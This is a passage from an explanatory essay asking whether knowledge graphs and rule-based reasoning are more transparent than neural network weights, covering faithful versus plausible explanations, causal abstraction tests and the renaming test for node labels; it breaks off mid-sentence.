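# Are Symbolic Graphs More Transparent Than Neural Network Weights?

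## What does it mean to reason with a graph, and what is claimed for it?

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its points, called nodes, stand for things or concepts, such as Santiago or airport, and its lines, called edges, stand for named relations between them, such as "capital of". Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, describe it as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, though they add that the definition remains contentious. Google made the phrase popular when it announced its own Knowledge Graph in 2012. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and many other companies followed, and volunteers maintain an open one called Wikidata. Sowa (1987), in *Semantic Networks*, traces the idea to a tree of categories that the philosopher Porphyry drew in the third century to illustrate Aristotle's method of definition, and the first computer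 versions, used for machine translation, date from around 1960.

Such graphs appeal partly because people can read them. Many researchers go further and hold that a system reasoning over a graph can explain its own answers, while a neural network, whose knowledge is stored in many learned numbers, cannot. Judging that claim first requires understanding how each kind of system gets from a question to an answer.

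### Facts, rules and a reasoning chain

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple made up of a node, a relation and another node. Schramm, Wehner and Schmid (2024), in *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs*, give the example "Klara worksAt BMW". The whole graph is a list of these triples, or formally a subset of V × E × V, where V is the set of nodes and E the set of relations. People often draw the list as circles and arrows for convenience.

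Triples alone can only give back what somebody has put in. To derive anything new the system needs rules. A rule has an IF part, its body, and a THEN part, its head, and both are patterns of triples with variables in place of some of the nodes. Hogan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary graph for a Chilean tourist board, and one of their rules defines a domestic flight:

*IF x has a flight to y, and x is in country z, and y is in country z, THEN x has a domestic flight to y.*

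Suppose the graph holds five facts:

1. Arica – flight – Santiago
2. Arica – country – Chile
3. Santiago – country – Chile
4. Santiago – flight – Lima
5. Lima – country – Peru

A traveller asks whether the flight from Arica to Santiago is domestic. No triple gives the answer. The inference engine, the program that applies the rules, looks for nodes to put in place of x, y and z so that every line of the body matches a fact. It finds x = Arica, y = Santiago and z = Chile, and the reasoning chain runs:

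- Arica has a flight to Santiago (fact 1).
- Arica is in Chile (fact 2).
- Santiago is in Chile (fact 3).
- Therefore Arica has a domestic flight to Santiago (the rule).

An engine that records these steps as it takes them produces a trace, which is what advocates mean when they speak of a system that explains itself. *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a survey of the field, calls this deductive reasoning, which applies general rules to particular facts. Chains can grow much longer, because the engine may add each conclusion to the graph as a new triple and run the rules again until they produce no new conclusions.

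The rule does not apply to the flight from Santiago to Lima, because z would have to be both Chile and Peru. The engine therefore derives nothing, and the conclusion the traveller should draw depends on which assumption is used. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the graph does not contain or imply is false, so the flight is not domestic. Under the open-world assumption, the graph may be incomplete, so whether the flight is domestic remains unknown. OWL, a standard language for giving the terms in a graph precise logical meanings, uses the open-world assumption. Readers need to know which assumption applies, but the chain of steps does not show it.

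### The same question put to a neural network

A neural network is also a graph of sorts. It has units joined by links, usually arranged in layers, and each link carries a number, its weight. To put the Arica question to a very simple one, give every city two input units, one for departures and one for arrivals. Set "Arica as departure" and "Santiago as arrival" to 1 and all the other inputs to 0. Each unit in the next layer, the hidden layer, multiplies every input by the weight on the link between them, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the hidden units' values:

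h_j = σ(Σ_i w_ji x_i)  and  score = σ(Σ_j v_j h_j)

Here x_i is the value of input i and h_j is the value of hidden unit j. The weights are w_ji and v_j, and σ is the squeezing function. A score of 0.97 would mean "almost certainly domestic".

The weights come from training. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) introduced a method that repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts every weight a little to reduce the difference. Nobody chooses a weight's value or decides what it should stand for.

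With 100 cities and 50 hidden units, this toy network has 10,050 weights. The weight from "Arica as departure" to the seventeenth hidden unit might be 0.37. It affects the score of every flight out of Arica, and the seventeenth hidden unit contributes to the score of every flight. Whatever the network has learned about Arica being in Chile is spread across the weights from Arica's two input units and mixed with everything else those weights encode, so that fact has no separate location in the network.

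*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts local representations, which give each entity one computing element, with schemes that have no such one-to-one correspondence. A local representation is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In the flight example, the input layer is local, but the hidden layer need not be.

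The inside of a neural network can have meaning. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on family relationships. The data, as described in cybertronai's *Family trees / kinship task*, covered two matching family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and twelve relations such as mother and nephew. The network learned to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, although the input stated none of them. But someone had to find these meanings after training, whereas the meaning of a node in a knowledge graph, or at least its name, is stated in advance.

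### Graphs that carry probabilities

Numbers do not by themselves make a system opaque, as Bayesian networks show. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark which variables depend directly on which, with a table of probabilities attached to each node. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, explains the idea with five variables:

```
             Season
            /      \
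           v        v
    Sprinkler      Rain
           \        /
            v      v
          Wet pavement
               |
               v
        Slippery pavement
```

The season affects both the chance of rain and the use of the sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement may be slippery. There is no arrow from season to slipperiness because the season affects it only through the other variables. The probability of any full combination of values is the product of five terms: P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet), where the bar means "given". If each variable has two values, the model needs eleven numbers, compared with thirty-one for a table of every combination. Each of the eleven can be stated in words, for instance as the chance that the pavement is wet when it has rained and the sprinkler was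 off. Reasoning can run with or against the arrows. A wet pavement makes both rain and the sprinkler more likely. If someone then sees that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely again, a pattern that Pearl and Russell call explaining away in *Bayesian Networks* (2010). Seeing the sprinkler on also suggests a dry season, but turning it on by hand does not, so to represent that action one deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler. Pearl stresses that the graph models the environment and not the process of reasoning about it, so a reader can understand every arrow and still not know which calculation produced a given answer.

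### Four kinds of system

Arguments about "symbolic" and "neural" systems often go astray because each word covers several designs. Four are worth keeping apart.

| Kind of system | Where its content comes from | How it would settle the Arica question |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built graph with logical inference | People write the facts and the rules | The engine matches a written rule to facts 1, 2 and 3 |
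| Graph or rules learned from data | A program extracts facts or finds rules in examples | The engine applies a rule that held often enough in the data |
| Neural model that consults a graph | People or programs supply the graph; training supplies the weights | The weights turn triples from the graph into an answer |
| Neural network alone | Training supplies the weights | The weights turn the names of the cities into a score |

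A rule learned from data looks just like one written by a person, but its justification is how well it fits the data. A program that mines a flight graph might find that most routes run both ways and produce the rule "IF x has a flight to y, THEN y has a flight to x." Hogan and colleagues explain the two usual measures of such a rule. Support is the number of its conclusions that the data confirm, and confidence is the share confirmed. They suppose, for illustration, that 187 of 195 capital cities have an international airport. The rule that a capital city has an international airport then has a confidence of 0.959, and it fails for Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein. A chain built on that rule is as readable as the domestic-flight chain, but its conclusion may be false.

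Neural models that use a graph vary widely. A graph neural network, for example, has the same pattern of connections as the knowledge graph. Each node holds a list of numbers and updates it from its neighbours' lists, using a function learned in training. A person can read the facts that go in, but it is harder to tell what the weights do with them. The same row of the table includes neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts, say in an image, and explicit rules reason over them. Much of the research is now on such mixtures. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that bring symbols into deep learning to help explain it. In 123 of them, the symbols were part of the running system. Another 79 extracted rules or similar descriptions from a trained network, and 71 used symbolic knowledge to guide training.

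### The case for symbols

Lenat and Marcus (2023) make the strongest version of the claim in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They argue that even a long argument from a system like Cyc, Lenat's large store of hand-written knowledge and rules of thumb, can be trustworthy and interpretable, because the full line of reasoning is always available and an auditor can check where the knowledge behind each step came from. A trace of the reasoning alone would not include those sources. If the traveller doubts that Arica is in Chile, a well-kept graph can show who entered fact 2 and on what authority, whereas no weight in the toy network has such a source.

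Hogan and colleagues argue from what numerical models lack. A model that turns each node of a graph into a list of numbers may rate a flight between two airports as highly plausible, but the reason may lie in a matrix of parameters that a reader cannot follow. A rule about return flights, by contrast, shows why the system predicted the new route. An expert can also inspect the rule before anyone relies on it, and it applies at once to an airport that was not in the data. Stan and colleagues trace the difficulty with deep networks to three properties: knowledge is spread over many parameters; many layers of nonlinear steps interact, so small changes can have complicated effects; and large networks can rely on correlations that predict well in training but mean nothing to the people concerned. A rule miner can also pick up an accidental regularity, but the resulting rule is written in plain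 words, so an expert has a chance of noticing the error.

The most influential argument in this area is about interpretable models rather than knowledge graphs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the second model matched the first everywhere, the first would be unnecessary, so the second must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and nobody can tell which. Even when the two models make the same prediction, they may use different information. An interpretable model avoids the problem because it is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches how the model reached its output.

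Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. A learning program called CORELS produced a much simpler model. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, which counts heavily against the assumption that a model with 130 factors must predict better than one with three rules. The example proves a little less than it seems to, however, because Rudin says COMPAS is probably simple enough to understand and is opaque mainly because it is secret.

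That assumption, that accuracy has to be paid for in interpretability, is what Rudin calls a myth, at least for data whose variables already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. In a project on New York's electrical grid the various algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in performance, and being able to read the results helped the team to correct the data and improve the predictions. Rudin also offers a more general reason. A finite set of data often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and if the collection is large, some member of it is likely to be simple. Finding that member is the hard part. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

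(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

so that with λ = 0.01 an extra rule has to earn its place by removing at least one percentage point of error. Not everyone accepts the conclusion. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, many interesting real problems have no adequate model of the transparent kind, and some argue that doctors should use whatever technology gives the best results on average, opaque or not.

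Advocates of knowledge graphs can easily use half of this argument. When an inference engine reasons over a graph, the facts and rules are the model, so there is no second model to distrust. The other half, the penalty on size, doesn't automatically apply, because nothing in the definition of a knowledge graph keeps it small.

### Three senses of transparency

Once we define "transparent", we can see how much depends on size. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can take in the entire model at once and work through every step of its calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that there is an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. Algorithmic transparency means that we understand how the learning method behaves and can prove, say, that it will settle on a single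 solution.

Anyone with a pencil can simulate the five facts and one rule about Chilean flights. No one can do this with a graph of fifty million triples, although each triple may still make sense on its own. Lipton therefore doubts that rule-based systems, decision trees or linear models are transparent by nature, and suggests that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a decomposable model can be easy to misread. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the weight on vaccination in predicting flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight has the same name in both cases, so the name doesn't show which case applies. Whether the names on a graph's nodes are more informative is a separate question.

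Algorithmic transparency hardly applies to a graph that people wrote by hand, since nothing was learned. The nearest equivalent is understanding the inference engine. Hogan and colleagues point out that, with all the features of the ontology language they describe, no algorithm can always decide in finite time whether one graph follows from another. Practical engines therefore restrict what the graph may express, miss some conclusions, or risk never finishing. For deep learning, Lipton found no guarantee that training would work on a new problem, and remarked that humans have none of the three forms of transparency either.

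Simulatability can mean that the whole model is small or that each answer takes little work, and a model can have one property without the other. A decision tree may have thousands of branches and still reach each answer in ten steps. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. One ground is having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades, and an applicant who meets it can receive it as the complete reason for the refusal. An inspector who wants to know which applicants the bank turns away would have to read all the grounds.

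## When is an explanation faithful to the system it explains?

A bank that refuses a loan and cites a recent delinquency gives the applicant a reason that is easy to understand. But if the bank's program refused the loan on other grounds, that reason misleads the applicant, who will try to fix the wrong problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithful explanations, which match how the system reached its output, and plausible ones, which people find convincing whether or not they are faithful. Researchers often confuse the two properties.

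### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be true and convincing without being faithful, as the toy flight network shows. Suppose every flight out of Arica in the training data was domestic, and the network learned to give a high score to any flight that leaves Arica, without comparing countries. It gives the flight from Arica to Santiago a score of 0.97, and a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, adds the sentence "Arica and Santiago are both in Chile." The sentence is true, and most travellers would accept it, but it isn't how the network produced the score. A traveller who takes it as the reason will expect a low score for a new route from Arica to Lima, in Peru, but the network will give that route 0.97 as well.

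An explanation can just as easily be faithful but uninformative. For any one flight only two inputs are on, so 150 of the network's 10,050 weights affect the score, with 100 running from the two active inputs to the hidden layer and 50 from there to the output. A single page could list all of these weights with every product and sum. The page would be perfectly faithful, but a traveller would learn nothing from it about Arica, Chile or domestic flights.

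Jacovi and Goldberg consider the plausible but unfaithful explanation the more dangerous of the two. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual reasoning. They also argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

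Unlike Rudin, they apply the same standard to models that are supposed to need no separate explanation. The claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified, and this applies to knowledge graphs too. Attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to the processing of another in many language models, were once treated as a built-in explanation, until several groups of researchers found reasons to doubt that they were faithful.

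They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will depart from what the model does on some inputs. Finding one such input is easy and proves little. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. The sentence about Chile, for example, might accurately describe how the network scores flights out of Santiago but not flights out of Arica. However, this argument assumes that an explanation is an approximation, and a set of rules need not be one.

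### A logical test

When the explanation is itself a set of rules, one can compare what the rules derive with what the model predicts. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, give the comparison an exact form. Let D be a dataset, meaning any finite set of facts. Let T_R(D) be the facts that the rules R derive from D in a single round of matching. Let T_M(D) be the facts that the model M predicts from the same D. Then:

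- R is sound for M if T_R(D) ⊆ T_M(D) for every D, so that the rules derive only what the model predicts.
- R is complete for M if T_M(D) ⊆ T_R(D) for every D, so that the rules derive everything the model predicts.
- R is faithful to M if it is both, so that T_R(D) = T_M(D) for every D.

Suppose a model predicts a return flight whenever the two airports are in the same country, and nothing otherwise. The rule "IF x has a flight to y, THEN y has a flight to x" is complete but not sound, because given a flight from Santiago to Lima, it derives a return flight that the model does not predict. Adding the conditions that x and y are both in Chile makes the rule sound but incomplete, since it misses return flights within Peru. Only a rule with the conditions "x is in country z, and y is in country z" is faithful.

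The test is demanding because the condition must hold for every D. On a dataset of Chilean domestic flights, all three rules agree perfectly with the model. Good agreement on test data therefore cannot establish faithfulness. A single dataset can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but showing that it is faithful requires a proof about how the model computes its predictions. Such proofs matter in practice because the rules that Neural-LP, a prominent learning system, extracts from its own trained model can be both unsound and incomplete.

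Even a rule set that passes may be less informative than the word "faithful" suggests, because the test compares only outputs, not the steps that produce them. One program might look up the countries of two airports and compare them, while another sorts all the airports by country first and then searches each group for flights. By this test, the same rule is faithful to both. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many evaluations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list this assumption without endorsing it, and the two flight programs give a reason to be cautious about it, since they reach the same outputs by different steps.

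### What a hand-built graph guarantees

A hand-built graph with logical inference passes the logical test by construction. The written rules are the model, so T_M and T_R are the same function and agree on every dataset. They also agree after any number of rounds, since both start each round from the same facts.

The guarantee covers the step from the facts and rules to the conclusion. Nothing else contributed to the conclusion, and the same rules will apply to the next dataset. If someone has wrongly entered Arica as a city in Peru, the engine will fail to derive that a flight from Arica to Santiago is domestic, and the rules will still be a completely faithful explanation of that failure.

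The guarantee also assumes that the engine does exactly what the rules prescribe. Hogan and colleagues noted that practical engines often miss some conclusions. In that case the written rules are complete for the engine but unsound, because they derive facts that the engine never outputs. And if a neural network translates the traveller's question into a query, or picks which of several derived answers to display, the rules describe only how the system derives answers from the query, not what the network does.

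Finally, faithfulness in the logical sense is a property of the whole rule set, not of an explanation of a single answer. Suppose the graph also contains the fact that Santiago is the capital of Chile and the rule that a capital is in its country. Two chains of inference then show that the flight from Arica is domestic, one using the stored fact about Santiago's country and the other using its status as capital. The rules permit both, so only a trace that the engine records as it runs can show which one it followed.

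### Intervention tests

When nobody wrote down a system's inner steps, researchers usually test an explanation causally. They change the part that the explanation names and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If the sentence about Chile were faithful, replacing Santiago with Lima would lower the network's score, but it does not. To test explanations that mark the important words in a text, researchers erase the words marked most important and expect the decision to change, or erase the least important and expect it to stay the same.

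A similar test exists for models that predict missing facts in a knowledge graph. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) defines a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, after retraining, pushes the predicted fact furthest down the ranking. In the paper's illustration, removing one triple moves a fact from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing two moves it to rank 31. Neither explanation is strictly better, because the first is shorter and the second has more effect. Retraining the model for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so most algorithms estimate the effect instead. Lonardi and colleagues also observe that these algorithms measure how much a triple affects the prediction without accounting for its meaning, so an explanation may pass the test and still not answer the user's question.

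Crude interventions can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful, or an unfaithful one look faithful. If we delete the stored fact that Santiago is in Chile from the graph with two chains, the engine still derives a domestic flight through the rule about capitals, even though the trace of the original answer was faithful. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides an example of the reverse error. A small language model chose between two options in questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yet the selected neurons did not seem to hold the model's knowledge of the capital, because hardly anything changed when Yavuz replaced their values with those from questions about other countries. The neurons took nearly the same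 values whatever the question, and the model depended on that constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal concerned Paris in particular.

### Causal abstraction, step by step

Copying values from another input, as Yavuz did in that control, is the basic operation in causal abstraction. This theory, developed largely by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, defines precisely what it means for a neural network to carry out a certain algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this approach with probing, in which a researcher trains a small model to read some property off a network's activity. A probe can succeed on activity that has no influence on the output. An interchange intervention tests for that influence directly by inserting the activity produced by one input into the network's run on another.

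Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. The task comes from psychology. Given two pairs of objects, say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two pairs of identical shapes count as "yes", and so do two pairs of different shapes, but one of each counts as "no". An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

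- B1: do the first two objects match?
- B2: do the last two objects match?
- Answer "yes" if B1 and B2 have the same value, and "no" otherwise.

Now take a network with four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1. In a lightly adapted version of their example, it computes:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)        h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)        h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
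k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
k3 = h1 + h2                k4 = h3 + h4

y  = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
```

Nothing in this list is named B1. The hypothesis is that B1 corresponds to the pair of units h1 and h2, with "match" when they are equal and "mismatch" when they differ, that B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way, and that the answer is "yes" when y is 0.

We can test the part about B1 with two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is 1, 1, 1, 0. Its first pair matches and its second does not, the network gives y = 0.01, and the answer is "no". Suppose the source is 1, 0, 0, 0, whose first pair is mismatched. It produces h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and its answer is also "no". We then run the base input through both systems, replacing B1 in the algorithm and h1 and h2 in the network with their values from the source. In the algorithm, B1 becomes "mismatch", so both pairs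 count as mismatched and the answer is "yes". In the network, h1 becomes 1 and h2 becomes 0. As a result, k1 and k2 are 0, k3 and k4 are 1, and y is 0, which also means "yes". Neither input gives "yes" on its own, so the replacement cannot have simply copied the source's answer.

All 256 combinations of the 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources agree, as do all 256 for B2. The proportion that agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, and a perfect score over all the variables means that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Scores below 100 per cent are one way to express degrees of faithfulness. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies such partial matches in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it adds three numbers. A layer may hold all three numbers separately, the sum of two of them, or the total, so an algorithm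 that describes one layer may fit another badly.

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as the example. When researchers trained a network on the matching task, they could not find any groups of units that corresponded to B1 and B2, but they did find the variables after a rotation. The activity of a layer with 16 units, for example, is a point in a space with 16 axes, and a rotation replaces these with new axes, each of which mixes several units. The researcher converts the activity to the new axes, swaps the values on some of them, converts back and lets the network finish its computation. A training procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers under intervention agree with the algorithm's as often as possible, so the test of an explanation includes a learned component.

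### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction allows that learned component, the alignment map, to be any map that can be undone, not only a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when any such map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct. It must be possible to reach every output from every layer. The network must also be large enough, and ordered in the right way, for the algorithm to fit inside it. Roughly, if each layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complex map can match any of the algorithm's variables to the layer's states and make each combination of values lead to the output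 that the algorithm requires.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In a small network that had learned the matching problem almost perfectly, rotations gave scores that fell sharply in the third layer, as in earlier work. Flexible non-linear maps scored close to the maximum in every layer. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached more than 80 per cent.

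A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned to do this. Yet Sutter and colleagues could align the same algorithm with models of all sizes, and the match was perfect for each model when its weights were random. The largest model began to succeed at the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect scores from the start. Rotations approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

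A high score therefore means little unless we know how flexible the map was. This is hardly a problem for an inference engine, because its programmer decided which part of memory holds which fact before any testing. For a neural network, researchers have to search for the correspondence, and a sufficiently powerful search will find one whether or not the network uses the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They connect it to an older dispute in philosophy, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a naive account of computation, almost any physical system implements almost any program. They answer that a contrived map may satisfy the definition of implementing an algorithm without giving a good explanation, because a good explanation predicts what happens in new cases. If a child solves the matching task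 with shapes and faces by computing B1 and B2, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. Likewise, a network that has the algorithm in a usable form should extend it to inputs that weren't used to fit the map. One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this, since the score was low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to fit the map.

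Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions, a common precaution, does not fully solve the problem, although the Pythia results give it some support. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent speaker of English follows: a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". They fitted a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to a Pythia model with about a billion parameters. Under this map, inserting activity from a sentence about a woman pushed the model towards plural verbs, as though it followed the invented rule. The map had linked two unrelated directions in the activity, one that separates men from women and one that affects whether the verb is singular or plural.

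The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis. When people add 27 and 64 they carry a one, and researchers had suggested that Llama 3.1, an open language model, might also have a variable for the carry. If so, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Interventions using the slightly more flexible map often had this kind of effect. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relies on those dimensions to add, even though changing them can control the answer. It isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

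*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends partial remedies: giving each variable its own separate group of components, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map may still pass. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, to be supplemented by other theory. That seems right, because a low score is good evidence against an explanation, but the support a high score gives depends on how tightly the map is limited and on which new cases it holds.

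### Several explanations that all pass

Even if an explanation passes with a reasonable map, competing explanations may pass equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such competitors in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both A and B", or as "A and not B, or B and not A". These procedures have different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

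They used the two approaches that researchers normally take. In the first, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed, and then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether. In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched for units that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

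As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

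These are toy networks, as Méloux and colleagues stress, and large language models might behave differently. The same team found 3,209 working circuits in just the final layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Yavuz examined the question in pretrained language models, using two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the one-step question about the country could make a model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Across three small models, the whole group switched the preference in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it alone. This happened mostly when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz identified that pattern only after looking at some of the data.

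The researcher's decisions add further variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in how to find and score circuits, and concludes that the evidence for a particular circuit does not hold up when those choices change. The same concern applies to attribution graphs and, in another form, to the reasoning that language models write for users.

How much it matters that different explanations can fit the same system equally well depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably on new inputs. But an applicant who wants to know whether a bank refused the loan on a lawful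 ground needs more than that, because two explanations that fit the program equally well may give different grounds.

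## Do the names on the nodes explain anything?

Replace every name in the graph of Chilean flights with a code. Arica becomes n1, Santiago n2, Chile n3, Lima n4 and Peru n5, while "flight", "country" and "domestic flight" become r1, r2 and r3. The first three facts now read n1 – r1 – n2, n1 – r2 – n3 and n2 – r2 – n3, and the rule reads:

*IF x r1 y, and x r2 z, and y r2 z, THEN x r3 y.*

The inference engine matches the same patterns as before, derives n1 – r3 – n2 and records the same three facts and one rule. Its trace is just as faithful, because the engine only checks whether two symbols are the same. But a traveller can no longer tell from the trace that the flight is domestic, or even that the trace is about flights. The same symbols could describe loans, with r1 for "has lent money to", r2 for "belongs to the family" and r3 for "has lent within the family to".

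The names therefore affect how a reader understands the graph, but not how the engine processes it. People disagree about whether this effect on the reader should count towards the system's transparency.

### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked several careless habits in AI research, including the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. One of his examples, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), is a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. By choosing that name, the researcher assumes what they still have to show, and they mislead themselves most of all. McDermott advised naming the loop G0034 instead, then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out part of understanding.

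He applied the same test to semantic networks, the forerunners of knowledge graphs. Suppose a program represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind by an IS-A link from a node HAPPINESS to a node STATE-OF-MIND. Rename the second node G1073, and the program contains only IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". (The IS-A link has ambiguities of its own.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, retells the example in the essay *Truly Part of You* and takes the renaming further. If every symbol is arbitrary, as in G1071(G1072, G1073), nobody can tell whether the program was about happiness, apples or hamburgers. Yudkowsky writes, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." Yudkowsky also asks whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge after losing it. A program that can add could work out the sum of seven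 and six again, but one that only stores Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen and repeats it on request would need a person to retype it. People can have the same limitation. Someone who has only heard facts about beavers may not recognise one chewing a log.

A program that fails the renaming test can still be useful. The flight engine gives correct answers under any names, though a traveller who asks about Arica needs somebody to translate n1 back into "Arica". The test shows how much of a reader's confidence came from the words. A reader who sees "Santiago" thinks of a large Spanish-speaking city near the Andes, but the node in our graph has only two flights and a country. A reader who forgets the difference will expect the system to draw conclusions for which it has no facts. Mitchell found the same effect in the names of tests. Machines had outscored people on benchmarks with names such as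 "reading comprehension", and the press reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although many of these benchmarks could reward statistical shortcuts.

### Wentworth's argument

McDermott criticized the use of grand words such as "understand". In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth applied the test to a much more respectable example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He used a Bayesian network in which the season affects the sprinkler and the rain, either of which wets the pavement.

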